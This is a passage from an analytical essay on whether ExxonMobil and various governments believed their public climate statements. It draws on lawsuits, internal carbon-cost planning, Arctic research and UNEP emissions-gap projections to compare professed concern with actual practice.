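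Swarup also cited a review by Kimberly Neuendorf, a specialist in content analysis at Cleveland State University, who criticised the study's method. Supran and Oreskes answered that ExxonMobil had paid for the review to use in litigation and that no peer-reviewed journal had published it. Both facts justify caution, but neither shows that Neuendorf was wrong about the coding. Their better answers are that two coders agreed closely and that Swarup did not dispute how any particular document was labelled. Reclassifying a few borderline cases would still leave a very large gap between the advertorials and the papers.

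### Whose belief counts as the company's

Exxon had scientists who accepted human-caused warming, publicists who cast doubt on it, and executives who may have doubted it themselves. What the company believed depends on whose views count as its own. If its scientists' views count, Exxon knew a great deal and hid it, whereas treating its official position as its belief would mean that Exxon sincerely doubted global warming just because Raymond said it did.

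Jennifer Lackey, a philosopher at Northwestern University, shows in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021) why a company's official position is a poor guide to what it believes. On one well-known theory, a group believes something when its members jointly agree to treat it as the group's view. Lackey imagines a tobacco company whose directors each believe that smoking is addictive and harmful, but who agree, for financial reasons, that the company's position is that it is neither. On the joint-agreement theory, the company now believes that smoking is safe, so its advertisements saying so are not lies. Any company could escape a charge of lying in the same way, by having its directors agree on a position. Lackey concludes that a group cannot adopt a belief, as it can an official position, simply because it is convenient.

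On Lackey's own account, a group believes a claim when a significant share of its *operative members* believe it and their reasons for believing it do not seriously conflict. Operative members are those whose role gives them authority over the matter. A group lies when it states something it believes to be false, intending to deceive.

This account makes it harder to infer ExxonMobil's belief from its scientific papers. Kheshgi co-authored 52 of the 72 peer-reviewed publications, so they are largely one researcher's work, even though they look like the considered view of a large company. Kheshgi had authority over the research but not, as far as the published record shows, over the advertising. The operative members for public statements were the managers who approved them. Some of their predecessors had certainly heard the science. The 1982 briefing to managers mentioned that if the Antarctic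 ice sheet melted, seas could rise by about five metres and flood Florida and Washington. But there is much less evidence of what the managers of 2000 privately thought.

Exxon's executives may have accepted the science and concealed it, in which case the advertorials were lies. Because so much money was at stake, they may instead have persuaded themselves that the science was weak, and the documents from Tillerson's tenure fit this explanation quite well. Or they may not have cared whether the advertorials were true. Lackey calls this "group bullshit", borrowing a term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, and gives the example of an oil company that declares its clean-up chemicals safe without checking. Group bullshit is a plausible description of the Sargasso Sea graph.

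The distinction matters for judging the executives' honesty, but less for judging the company's conduct, because an advertisement can mislead whatever its sponsor believes. It also seems odd to excuse ExxonMobil because its executives disagreed with its scientists. Companies employ specialists so that executives do not have to work everything out for themselves, and an oil company whose geologists reported a dry well could hardly advertise a productive one because its chief executive was optimistic. In this sense ExxonMobil had an inverse gap, although the evidence that its leaders personally believed in the danger while denying it is considerably weaker.

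### The deception lawsuits

Some recent evidence concerns executives more directly, although it is about a supposed remedy for climate change. For years ExxonMobil advertised its research into making fuel from algae. In 2019 Maura Healey, then attorney general of Massachusetts, sued the company under the state's consumer protection law. The Intercept (2019) reports that Healey called such advertisements "false and misleading". ExxonMobil (2020) said the suit came from a plan by plaintiffs' lawyers, climate activists and special interests to force a political agenda.

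In October 2026 Kusnetz, in *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (2026), reported that the state's court filings contained previously undisclosed documents about the company's internal deliberations. They include testimony by Joseph Weissman, a scientist in the algae programme, about a press release in which ExxonMobil presented algae fuel as a climate solution it would soon produce at scale. According to Regunberg (2026), in *New documents show just how much Exxon knew*, Weissman called its claims "patently false" and added, "And I told them so." Regunberg is openly hostile to ExxonMobil, and the state chose which testimony to file, but the words come from a sworn deposition. (A 1992 paper on melting Arctic ice, which Regunberg's *New Documents Expose Exxon’s Attempt to Suppress Damning Climate Evidence* (2026) describes, is better evidence of how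 the company planned.)

Researchers also warned in 2020 that algae produced only a fraction of the target amount of oil outside the laboratory, according to Business Report's *ExxonMobil promoted a biofuels breakthrough despite internal doubts*, which draws on *The Wall Street Journal*. The company kept promoting the technology to investors. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Criticized ICN Stories Publicly, But Privately, Didn’t Dispute The Findings* reports that Darren Woods, Tillerson's successor, approved one algae advertisement that other company officials thought might wrongly imply the research was ready to scale up.

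Weissman's testimony, if accurate, is a record of a scientist telling the people responsible for a particular statement about algae that it was false. Nobody has produced a similar record for the climate advertorials. The testimony makes it more credible that ExxonMobil would publish a claim after its own expert had objected, but it cannot show what Raymond believed about global warming in 2002.

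Massachusetts may not need to prove what ExxonMobil believed. Under the state's consumer law, a statement can be deceptive if it tends to mislead consumers, whether or not the seller intended it to. The state is still gathering evidence. *Exxon Rips Mass. AG For Greenwash 'Fishing Expedition'* (Manganis, 2026) reports that in April 2026 ExxonMobil asked the court to limit the questioning of its witnesses, calling the state's list of topics a "massive fishing expedition". ExxonMobil won a 2019 trial in New York over what it told investors about the carbon costs in its planning.

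A case from Colorado could decide how many of these disputes reach trial. The city and county of Boulder are suing ExxonMobil and the Canadian oil company Suncor over the local effects of climate change. According to CBS News' *Supreme Court to weigh energy companies' bid to end Boulder climate-change lawsuit* (2026), the companies asked the US Supreme Court to block the suit. They argue that federal law rules out state-law claims over worldwide emissions. The justices heard *Suncor v. Boulder* on 5 October 2026. In *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case* (2026), Ford thought the outcome was uncertain.

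The Court's ruling could determine whether more than two dozen similar claims proceed, according to Kusnetz's *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (2026). The Court is not deciding whether anyone lied, but if the companies win, many of those claims may end before a jury can examine the documents. The Court usually decides cases argued in October by the end of the following June, so a ruling may not come until the summer of 2027.

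## What internal planning shows about belief

A company can lose money if its planning figures are wrong. If ExxonMobil assumed too low a price on carbon emissions when it approved an oil field, it could spend billions of dollars on a field that later lost money. A chief executive who plays down global warming in a speech runs no comparable risk. Planning figures are therefore more likely than speeches to reflect what a company expects, particularly if it never meant to publish them.

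Internal plans can still mislead an observer about what a company believes. Managers who want funding for a project have a reason to make its costs look low. Engineers often design for worse conditions than they expect, and a regulator may make a company plan for a danger it doubts. Two departments may also use similar names for figures that measure different things. Such confusion was central to *People v. Exxon Mobil*, which a New York court heard in 2019. According to the law firm White & Case, it was the first US trial over how a company manages and discloses climate risks.

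### ExxonMobil's two carbon costs

From about 2007, ExxonMobil's planners made two separate assumptions about what climate policy would cost. One, the **proxy cost of carbon**, expressed everything governments might do to discourage fossil fuels, including carbon taxes, fuel-economy standards and support for renewable energy, as a single price per ton of carbon dioxide. The company's forecasters used it to estimate how much oil and gas the world would buy. For the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, it was about $60 a ton by 2030 and $80 by 2040, according to the judge's decision in *People v Exxon Mobil Corp* (Ostrager, 2019). ExxonMobil published lower figures for poorer countries, and none for any year before 2030.

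The **GHG cost** (short for greenhouse gas) covered only what a government might charge a particular project for its own emissions. Planners entered it as an expense when estimating whether a new investment would be profitable. ExxonMobil listed default GHG costs in a confidential manual sent to about 150 business units, and local planners could replace them with better information. Until 2014 the defaults were lower than the $80 proxy cost. In the Canadian province of Alberta, where the company extracts heavy oil from sand, planners used a figure much lower than the defaults. The state said they assumed a flat $24 a ton for decades and applied it to only part of each project's emissions.

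The New York Attorney General (2018) sued ExxonMobil, alleging that it in effect kept two sets of books, according to PBS's *Exxon Mobil wins lawsuit over climate change risks*. The company allegedly told investors that it was allowing in full for the cost of future climate rules, but used lower costs, or none, when it chose projects and valued its reserves.

The state also alleged that senior managers knew the company's account of its practice was misleading. It said the company's greenhouse gas manager had warned them of this in May 2014, including chief executive Rex Tillerson. ExxonMobil then raised its internal figures, and planners found that the change would bring "massive GHG costs" and "large write-downs" of reserves. According to the state, managers then told the planners to use only the charges already in law and to assume that these would never rise.

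### How the choice of figure changes a project's profit

The state's most striking example was Kearl, an oil sands project in Alberta. The complaint, as quoted by Courthouse News, alleges that the company cut Kearl's projected carbon costs by about 94%, or C$14 billion, by using existing charges instead of the proxy cost. The projected bill would therefore have been roughly C$15 billion at the proxy cost and less than C$1 billion at the existing charges.

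A simplified example shows how a reduction of that size can arise. Suppose an oil sands project will produce 50 million barrels in 2040, earn $10 a barrel before carbon costs, and emit 4 million tons of carbon dioxide. Its profit that year depends on the carbon price and the share of its emissions the government charges for.

| Price per ton | Emissions charged | Carbon cost | Profit in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
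| $80 | all | $320 million | $180 million |
| $24 | all | $96 million | $404 million |
| $24 | one fifth | $19 million | $481 million |

The carbon cost is 94% lower in the bottom row than in the top row, and the estimated profit is more than two and a half times as large. But the project makes money in every row, so a manager might approve it whichever figure the planners used.

The difference also looks smaller to someone deciding years in advance. Companies discount future profits because money received later is worth less to them than money now. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a manager in 2015 would value the $301 million gap between the top and bottom rows at only about $28 million. The state's figure for Kearl was undiscounted, which made the choice of carbon cost look more important to an investment decision than it probably was.

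The choice can matter more near the end of a field's life, when profits are thin and a modest extra cost is enough to close it. YubaNet reports that the state claimed the company had overestimated the economic life of Cold Lake, another Alberta site, by 28 years and its reserves by more than 300 million barrels.

### Why the judge ruled for ExxonMobil

According to Inside Climate News, ExxonMobil did not dispute that its public figure was higher than the one it applied to investments. It argued that the two figures measured different things. *Exxon Mobil Corporation's Pre-Trial Memorandum* (2019) gives the example of a fuel tax that drivers pay at the pump. The tax reduces demand for oil, so it belongs in the proxy cost, but it doesn't make an oil field more expensive to run. The proxy cost still affected every project indirectly, because lower expected demand meant a lower expected oil price.

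The company also explained why it raised its internal figures. In June 2014 it adopted the same numbers for both costs in OECD countries from 2030 onwards, because it assumed those countries would eventually replace their mix of rules with a carbon tax. Tillerson testified that Alberta relied on the oil sands for jobs and tax revenue and did not want to put the industry out of business.

Judge Ostrager ruled for ExxonMobil after a 12-day trial. The state did not have to prove intent to deceive, but it had to show that the company had misled investors about something that would matter to a reasonable investor. The judge found that ExxonMobil had presented the two costs as separate. In a 2014 report, the company said that business units must include GHG costs "where appropriate" and that it did not publish the economic assumptions behind its investments.

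The state had little evidence that the difference mattered to investors. It called no investor who claimed to have been misled, and ExxonMobil's share price had not risen when the 2014 report came out. One of the state's experts substituted the proxy cost for the GHG cost in 27 of the company's project models. The projects still returned an average of 12.7% a year, and all of them brought in more cash than they cost. The expert conceded that at least 19 of the models were not used for investment decisions, and admitted not understanding some of them.

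The judge was right that this was a weak fraud case, but ExxonMobil's public account was easier to misunderstand than the ruling suggests. Tillerson told shareholders in 2016 that the company's carbon price "gets put into all of our economic models" for investment decisions. The judge thought this matched the company's practice because the proxy cost influenced the oil price in each model. A shareholder could just as easily have taken it to mean an $80 charge on each ton that an Alberta project emitted in 2040. Rodger Reed, a Wells Fargo analyst whose testimony the state presented, apparently made a similar mistake, although it did not change his view of the shares.

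If the state was right about the facts, ExxonMobil professed more concern about future climate rules than it showed in its project plans, which is an ordinary gap. On climate science it had an inverse gap. The two are compatible because they concern different beliefs. A planner could be certain that carbon dioxide warms the planet and still expect Alberta to tax it lightly. The $24 figure is therefore hardly any evidence of what ExxonMobil thought about the climate, though it is evidence of what the company expected from Alberta's politicians.

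### Platforms, pipelines and sea ice

Companies reveal more about their view of the climate itself when they pay to protect equipment from it than when they decide whether to cut emissions. One company's emissions cut removes only a tiny share of the risk (*r* in the earlier inequality), but building a platform higher removes nearly all of the risk to it (*r* is close to 1), whatever other companies and countries do.

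The Los Angeles Times article *Big oil companies united to fight regulations* (2015) describes several such precautions. In 1989 Shell announced that it was redesigning a $3 billion North Sea gas platform because global warming would raise sea levels. It added a metre or two to the deck's planned height of 30 metres above the water. In 1996 Mobil's engineers wrote in the specifications for the Sable gas project, off Nova Scotia, that designers could assume half a metre of sea-level rise from global warming during the project's 25-year life. A year later Mobil ran a newspaper advertisement calling climate science too uncertain to justify a plan of action that might damage economies.

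Mobil's figure of half a metre of sea-level rise in 25 years was far more than most scientists expected. The IPCC's central estimate in its 1995 assessment was about the same rise by 2100. Mobil's figure looks like an engineer's safety margin for a bad case rather than the company's forecast.

A company can also have good reason to build in such a margin without being convinced of the danger. Suppose raising a $3 billion platform would cost $30 million and would save the platform from destruction if the sea rose enough. The work is worth paying for if the company thinks the chance of such a rise is above 1%, so it would raise the platform whether it put the chance at 20% or 95%. The decision shows only that the company did not consider the danger negligible.

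ExxonMobil made much the same argument to the newspaper. A spokesman said that planners of large projects routinely consider many risks, likely and unlikely. This is a fair account of engineering practice, but it is hard to reconcile with the industry's public argument. The companies took precautions to protect their own equipment from an uncertain climate, while publicly citing that uncertainty as a reason to wait. They could reply that a taller platform costs much less than a national limit on emissions, but that reply addresses only the cost of acting, and Mobil's advertisement also attacked the science.

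Companies took some of the precautions partly to satisfy regulators. Engineers for Europipe, a gas pipeline from the North Sea to Germany whose owners included Exxon and Shell, called climate change a "most uncertain parameter" in 1994 but still recommended protection against it. One of them, Romke Bijker, said this was partly to win over the German authorities. By the early 2000s Canada required companies to consider climate change in their plans. A precaution a company takes to get a permit reveals less about its beliefs than one it chooses freely.

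Exxon's research in the Arctic is better evidence, because the company stood to gain from the answer. The Los Angeles Times' *What Exxon knew about the Earth's melting Arctic* describes a research team that Ken Croasdale led from 1986 to 1992 at Imperial Oil, Exxon's Canadian subsidiary. The team used climate models from NASA and a Canadian government centre to study the Beaufort Sea, where ice limited drilling to about two months a year. It concluded that doubling carbon dioxide would lengthen the season to three months, and possibly five. Croasdale said in 1992 that the longer season might cut the cost of exploratory drilling and construction by 30% to 50%.

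In 1990, Exxon's board told a shareholder that the facts about global warming were "very unclear". In 1999, chief executive Lee Raymond dismissed climate projections as based on "completely unproven" models or speculation, although the company's own researchers had relied on such models to plan for the Arctic.

The researchers had doubts too. Croasdale thought the science was too uncertain to justify investing in the expectation of a longer season, and advised the company only to allow for possible damage, such as from bigger waves and thawing ground. Another engineer on the team warned that thaw could make the ground settle under existing northern buildings, but he did that work in his spare time. It is less clear how the company acted on these warnings. Brian Flannery, Exxon's former climate adviser, said that much of the work to strengthen its northern structures was part of routine maintenance.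 Exxon took the possibility of a warmer Arctic seriously enough to study it for six years, but there is little evidence that it invested large sums based on the results.

The Massachusetts attorney general's court filings of April 2026 brought to light a related paper from 1992, *Climate Change Impacts on Northern Offshore Petroleum Operations*. Regunberg quotes its prediction that thinner ice would make offshore work "easier and less costly". The paper is useful evidence that people at the company were considering the commercial effects of warming while it publicly stressed doubt. It is weaker evidence of concealment, since Croasdale told an audience of academics and government researchers much the same thing that year. The prediction also depended on the ice retreating as modeled.

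A much weaker argument, made by some critics of the industry, is that patents for Arctic equipment are a sign that oil companies were preparing for ice-free waters. The archive Climate Files, for example, lists a 1984 Shell patent for an Arctic offshore platform. But Imperial had been drilling in the Beaufort Sea since the early 1970s, and companies working there needed equipment that could withstand ice. They would have had reason to patent such designs even if they expected the ice to stay as it was.

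### Governments' own projections

Governments also produce projections for practical decisions, and these can differ sharply from what their leaders say. In 2018 the administration of President Donald Trump, who had called climate change a hoax, proposed to freeze US fuel-economy standards for new cars after 2020. Federal law required the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to assess the environmental effects first. In its draft environmental impact statement, the agency projected that the planet would be about 3.5°C warmer in 2100 than at the end of the 20th century, or roughly 4°C warmer than before industrialisation. It estimated that the freeze would add about 0.003°C and presented this as a very small effect.

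The agency took its projection of severe warming from a standard scenario in which the world adopts no major new climate policies, rather than making a fresh forecast. It had used a similar scenario in 2012, when Barack Obama's administration was tightening the same standards, and the estimated effect on temperature was tiny then too. Officials thus produced much the same projection under a president who campaigned for climate action and one who mocked it. The projection is therefore almost no evidence of what either president believed, even though a government that projects such severe warming while loosening its rules seems to be admitting that it believes in the danger and does not care.

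The agency's argument for the freeze depended on the size of *r*, not on doubt about the science. The same argument could excuse almost anyone, because nearly every source of emissions looks negligible compared with the world total. Obama's officials had similar numbers and tightened the standards anyway.

The second Trump administration went further. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which gave it the legal basis for limiting vehicle emissions. When the EPA proposed repealing this endangerment finding in 2025, it disputed both the climate science and its own legal authority. It did not rely on the scientific challenge in the final repeal, issued in February 2026. Instead, it argued mainly that the Clean Air Act does not authorise it to regulate vehicle emissions to address global climate change. It added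 that even eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would make no material difference to the climate.

The repeal was a final rule, but health and environmental groups challenged it that same month in the federal appeals court in Washington, and a coalition of states later joined them.

The EPA's retreat from the scientific argument does not show that its leaders had accepted the science. Lawyers for a sincere sceptic might also have defended the repeal on legal grounds because they thought a court was more likely to agree with them. The 2018 statement is more informative about the physical danger because it contains an explicit estimate of warming, but it too was written to settle a narrow question about cars.

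Planning documents usually show only what a company believed about risks to its own business. When the geographer Stephen Lonergan presented Imperial Oil with a study of how warming might affect its northern operations, one engineer replied that he only wanted to know what would happen to the permafrost and the company's pipelines at Norman Wells, an oil town in northern Canada. Mobil's designers needed the height of the sea at one gas field, and ExxonMobil's planners in Alberta needed the local price of carbon. None of them had to estimate how much warming would harm people elsewhere, and in the Beaufort Sea that warming might even have made Exxon money. The prospectus that Anthropic filed in 2026 calls for similar care, because companies write prospectuses to warn investors about risks to their money, which may be quite different from the risks to everyone else.

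## How far national emissions depart from climate pledges

Governments publish their climate pledges, so outsiders can check them against laws and emissions without leaked memos or a court case. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) does this every year. ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) reports UNEP's October 2026 projections of 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if countries keep their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies. The difference is only 0.2°C, so most of the distance to the Paris goal comes from pledges that are too weak, and a smaller part from pledges that governments are not on course to keep.

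### Ambition, implementation and delivery

"The emissions gap" often refers to any of three shortfalls. The sizes in the table come from UNEP's 2026 summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), and from UNEP's 2025 report, which Tandon and Keating (2025) describe in detail in *UNEP*. Tonnes here are tonnes of carbon dioxide or the equivalent amount of other greenhouse gases. The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025.

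| Shortfall | What it compares | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Ambition gap | Emissions if countries meet their pledges, against a path that meets the temperature goal | In 2035, 16 billion tonnes for 1.5°C and 6 billion for 2°C |
| Implementation gap | Emissions under current policies, against the pledges | In 2030, 5 to 7 billion tonnes, or about 2 billion less without the US pledge |
| Delivery gap | Actual emissions, against what current policies should produce | No estimate, since UNEP assumes that governments carry out their policies |

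The implementation gap is the best evidence of whether a government's pledge is sincere, because the government chooses both the pledge and most of the policies meant to meet it. The ambition gap cannot be attributed to any one government, because countries agreed on a temperature goal in Paris but never on how to divide the emissions cuts. Each can therefore maintain that its own pledge is a fair share and that others have offered too little. The ambition gap does show that governments as a group have pledged less than their shared goal requires.

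Whether a country meets its climate pledge depends heavily on luck. Global emissions seem to have fallen by 0.1 billion tonnes in 2025, although emissions from fossil fuels rose. Emissions from forests and other land fell by about 0.5 billion tonnes, partly because there were fewer wildfires than in 2024, which had little to do with climate policy. But if a government bans forest clearing and persistently fails to enforce the ban, observers have good reason to doubt the government's commitment.

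Timing also matters for the implementation gap. A government that has just announced a target for 2035 will usually not have passed all the laws needed to reach it, and that isn't a broken promise. In late 2026, a similar gap for 2030 is stronger evidence that a government isn't keeping its pledge, because only four years are left.

UNEP stopped counting the American pledge after the country's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect in January 2026. This widened the ambition gap by about 2 billion tonnes and narrowed the implementation gap by about the same amount, since a country without a pledge cannot fall short of one. Treating the two gaps as one can therefore mislead, because anyone who tracked only the implementation gap would have recorded an improvement.

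### How UNEP builds its estimates

UNEP draws on several modelling groups, which estimate each large country's emissions under policies adopted by a cut-off date. For the 2025 report the cut-off was November 2024, except for American rollbacks, which were included if announced by September 2025. Dafnomilis, Scheewel and colleagues (2025) make similar estimates for the European Commission in *Progress of major emitters towards climate targets*. They count laws and executive orders but leave out plans that no policy instrument supports.

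The modellers then convert the pledges into tonnes of emissions. Some countries promise one cut unconditionally and a deeper one if richer countries help to pay, so UNEP runs separate scenarios for unconditional and conditional pledges. Since most pledges end in 2035, its main scenarios assume that governments continue with a similar level of effort for the rest of the century. UNEP then feeds the emissions into FaIR, a simple climate model that approximates the results of larger ones.

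UNEP's headline temperatures are levels that warming has about a two-in-three chance of staying below. Its 2.8°C figure for current policies is therefore not a best guess, and warming under those policies has roughly a one-in-three chance of exceeding it.

Other groups' warming estimates differ somewhat. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from an independent research project, estimates 2.7°C of warming under current policies, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4°C, and 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets. Where a country's target is weaker than its expected emissions, the group uses the expected emissions, so it does not treat a weak target as a plan to pollute more. Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026), from a coalition with industry backing, finds the world on track for about 2.5°C. The differences between these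 estimates are larger than the change that a round of new pledges has made to any of them.

UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) gives 2.3°C of warming if countries meet all their pledges, 2.5°C if they meet only the unconditional ones, and 2.8°C under current policies. A year earlier the figures were 2.6°C, 2.8°C and 3.1°C. Of the 0.3°C fall in each, 0.1°C came from changes in method, and UNEP warned that the American withdrawal would cancel another 0.1°C, which leaves about 0.1°C from everything else that governments pledged and enacted in the meantime.

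In 2026, UNEP raised its projection of warming under the pledges by 0.1°C, citing the American withdrawal and revised estimates of past emissions. The new figure of 2.6°C appears to correspond to the 2025 figure of 2.5°C for unconditional pledges, not the lower figure of 2.3°C. Climate Action Tracker had already removed the American targets in 2025, and its estimate for the 2030 and 2035 targets did not change.

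The 2026 ambition gap can also mislead. UNEP reports that pledges would leave a gap of 16 billion tonnes in 2035, but the gap would have been 25 billion if measured against the 1.5°C path in the 2025 report. The figure fell because UNEP replaced that path, which had assumed deep cuts from 2020 that never happened. On the new path, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C before returning to 1.5°C by 2100, with only about an even chance of success. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist at Imperial College London who worked on the report, stresses that the smaller gap does not indicate progress. The new path still requires global emissions to fall 45% between 2025 and 2035, and the pledges would cut them by 11 to 15%.

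### Four governments and their targets

Dafnomilis and colleagues compared current policies with pledges for 25 large emitters, counting the European Union as one. Their models give different projections, so they count a country as on track if its whole range of projected emissions lies below its target, and off track if the whole range lies above. For unconditional 2030 pledges, nine countries were on track, nine were off track and six had ranges that included their targets. The remaining emitter, Egypt, has only a conditional pledge. The table shows six of the 25.

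| Country | 2030 pledge | 2035 pledge | Projected change from 2021 to 2035, current policies | On track for 2030 / 2035? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 40–45% below 2005 | 45–50% below 2005 | Down 15–20% | No / no |
| China | CO2 peak before 2030; CO2 per unit of GDP over 65% below 2005 | 7–10% below peak | Down 10–20% | Possibly / yes |
| United States (pledges since withdrawn) | 50–52% below 2005 | 61–66% below 2005 | Down 3% by 2030 | No / no |
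| European Union | At least 55% below 1990 | 66.25–72.5% below 1990 | Down almost 45% | Possibly / possibly |
| United Kingdom | 68% below 1990 | 81% below 1990 | Down 15–20% | No / no |
| Russia | 30% below 1990 | 33–35% below 1990 | Roughly stable | Yes / yes |

Canada missed a legally binding target. Under the Kyoto Protocol, it had to keep its average emissions from 2008 to 2012 at 6% below the 1990 level. By 2011, its emissions were nearly a fifth above the 1990 level. A country that missed its Kyoto target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30% penalty. Canada could have complied by buying emission credits abroad, which its environment minister, Peter Kent, said would cost about C$14 billion. Instead, it announced its withdrawal from the protocol in December 2011 and left a year later, about two weeks before the target period ended.

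A treaty that any party can leave on a year's notice binds a government only loosely. Canada's exit from the Kyoto Protocol is weak evidence on its own of what the country's leaders believed, because even a government worried about warming might have refused to pay C$14 billion to foreign sellers of emissions credits. The decade before the exit is more informative, because neither the Liberal government that ratified the treaty in 2002 nor the Conservative government that followed adopted policies strong enough to bring emissions anywhere near the target.

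China's targets are much more cautious. It promised to have 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar power by 2030 and had passed that by 2025. Its pledge to cut emissions per unit of economic output allows total emissions to grow a great deal. If a country's economy becomes five times as large while its emissions per unit of output fall by 65%, its total emissions rise by 75% (5 × 0.35 = 1.75).

China's first promise of an absolute cut is cautious too. Dafnomilis and colleagues expect existing policies to bring its emissions 10 to 20% below their 2021 level by 2035. China has pledged to cut them to 7 to 10% below their peak, which is later and higher than the 2021 level, so existing policies should achieve more than it has promised. Whether China meets the target is therefore weak evidence of its concern. Its construction of renewable power is better evidence of commitment, though not necessarily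 to the climate. China installs as much renewable power as the rest of the world combined, according to the Energy Transitions Commission, but it would have commercial reasons to do so even if it were indifferent to warming. Its emissions may not have peaked yet. UNEP had expected a peak in 2025, but preliminary data show another increase that year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action* (2026).

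American pledges have depended on who was president. Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement, Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump left again. Even before Trump returned, the country was on course to miss Biden's pledge to roughly halve emissions from 2005 levels by 2030. Existing policies would have cut emissions by 12% between 2021 and 2030, leaving the total decline since 2005 well short of half. After Trump's rollbacks, Dafnomilis and colleagues expected a cut of only 3%. They estimate that the rollbacks add about 1 billion tonnes a year by 2030 and 1.5 billion by 2035. In 2025 American emissions grew by 133 million tonnes, more than any other country's, as electricity demand rose and coal power recovered.

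Under Biden, the United States government voiced more concern about climate change than its policies matched, as is common. Under Trump, that gap has largely closed because the government no longer voices the concern, and emissions are higher as a result. A smaller gap is not an improvement if a government closes it by voicing less concern.

The European Union is the clearest case of a pledge backed by enforceable law. Its climate law makes the 55% cut by 2030 binding. Power stations and factories in its carbon market must hand over an allowance for every tonne they emit. Those that fail to must pay a fine of €100 a tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still owe the allowance. Member states have annual limits for most other emissions, and a state that exceeds its limit must make up the excess, plus 8%, the following year.

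Even so, the Union is only possibly on track. Policies adopted at EU level would bring emissions to within about 2% of the 2030 target, while those adopted by the member states would not reach it. The Union can also amend its own law, so a legal target makes backing out slower and more visible, but not impossible. Britain also has legally binding targets, but Dafnomilis and colleagues expect it to miss its pledges for both 2030 and 2035. Its High Court ruled the government's plans for meeting the legal targets unlawful in 2022 and again in 2024.

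### Which pledges experts believe

David Victor, Marcel Lumkowsky and Astrid Dannenberg surveyed more than 800 experts in climate policy and science for a 2022 article, *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy*. They asked how ambitious various countries' pledges were and how likely the countries were to honour them. The experts generally considered the more ambitious pledges more credible, and they rated Europe highest on both ambition and credibility. The quality of a country's political institutions explained its credibility better than the costs and benefits of cutting emissions did.

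This is hard to reconcile with the country projections. Rogelj observes that the countries on track typically set targets much weaker than their current trends, and in the table, Russia is on track while Britain and Canada are not. The disagreement may be partly about what credibility means. An expert who trusts a government to make a serious effort may call its pledge credible even if current policies fall somewhat short. The experts may also have been too optimistic about well-governed countries. Their answers are opinions about the future, and many came from people who work in the process they were judging, whereas the projections are based on existing laws. But the experts could also consider laws that a competent government would still have time to pass, which the projections leave out.

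Longer-term promises are even harder to judge. UNEP's 2026 report projects 2.6°C of warming if countries meet their pledges up to 2035, and 2.1°C if they also meet every promise to reach net-zero emissions, usually by around the middle of the century. The half-degree difference depends on promises that most of today's leaders will not be in office to keep.

Rogelj led a team that rated countries' net-zero targets in *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk* (*Science*, 2023). The researchers looked at 35 countries and asked whether each target was legally binding, whether a published plan explained how to reach it, and whether existing policies were expected to reduce emissions over the next decade. About 90% of the targets fell short of the top rating, though those of the European Union and Britain earned it. The team projected that warming would stay below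 2°C if every country kept its net-zero promise, but would reach about 2.6°C under existing policies alone.

These criteria have an advantage over an opinion survey because a government has to give something up to meet each of them. A government that doesn't mean to cut emissions can easily announce a target for 2050, but it has less reason to pass a law under which campaigners can sue it. The method has limits, since Britain earned a high rating but is off track for 2030.

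Later evidence gives little reason to raise the ratings as a whole. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) counts 137 of 198 countries and territories with a net-zero target. Among all the governments and companies it tracks, adoption of new targets has stalled, and few have dropped existing ones. The report identifies follow-through on existing targets as the greater concern. The most optimistic warming projection in UNEP's reports, which assumes that all promises are kept, rose from 1.9°C in 2025 to 2.1°C in 2026. Rogelj attributes the rise mainly to American rollbacks.

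### Have the pledges made any difference?

Projected warming has fallen considerably since governments adopted the Paris Agreement, which suggests that their pledges were not empty talk. UNEP says projections stood at 3 to 3.5°C in 2015, and another of its estimates, cited by Tandon and Keating, put warming under the policies of that time at just below 4°C. Global emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since. Over the past decade, emissions fell by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes in 63 countries but rose by 7.2 billion in 124 others.

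The Paris Agreement did not cause all of this decline. Solar and wind power spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts because they became cheap, and a government with no concern about global warming might now build a solar farm to save money. The Energy Transitions Commission finds that clean technology is advancing quickly only where it is already economically attractive. Some of the decline also comes from better data and models, as in 2025.

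Yet policy helped make the technology cheap. Germany and later China subsidised solar power when it was expensive, and the cost fell as manufacturers produced more panels. UNEP also finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions. Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of the pledges from that of falling prices, and doing so may be impossible because each encouraged the other. Many governments seem to have meant at least part of what they pledged in 2015. However, most of the gains came early. Climate Action Tracker finds that collective progress has stalled for five years, with advances in some countries cancelling out retreats in others.

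### Why a kept pledge can reveal less than a missed one

Suppose two countries would each emit 100 million tonnes in 2035 without any climate policies. The first pledges to stay below 110 million, adopts no policies and emits 100 million. The second pledges to cut its emissions to 50 million, taxes carbon, closes coal plants and emits 70 million. The first beats its pledge by 10 million tonnes and the second misses by 20 million, but only the second has reduced its emissions, by 30 million tonnes and at some cost to its voters.

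Several real pledges resemble the first country's. Viet Nam is on track for its unconditional 2030 pledge, although its emissions are likely to grow by about 75% between 2021 and 2035. Russia chose 1990 as its baseline, just before the Soviet economy collapsed, causing emissions to fall. Dafnomilis and colleagues calculate that Russia could almost double its emissions per person from the 2019 level and still meet its 2030 target.

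Türkiye measures its promised cut from a forecast. It says it will emit 640 million tonnes in 2035, 465 million less than it otherwise would. That implies a forecast of about 1,105 million tonnes and a cut of 42%. A government that chooses its own forecast can make its cut look larger by forecasting higher emissions. UNEP expects Türkiye to emit less than its pledge allows, even without new policies.

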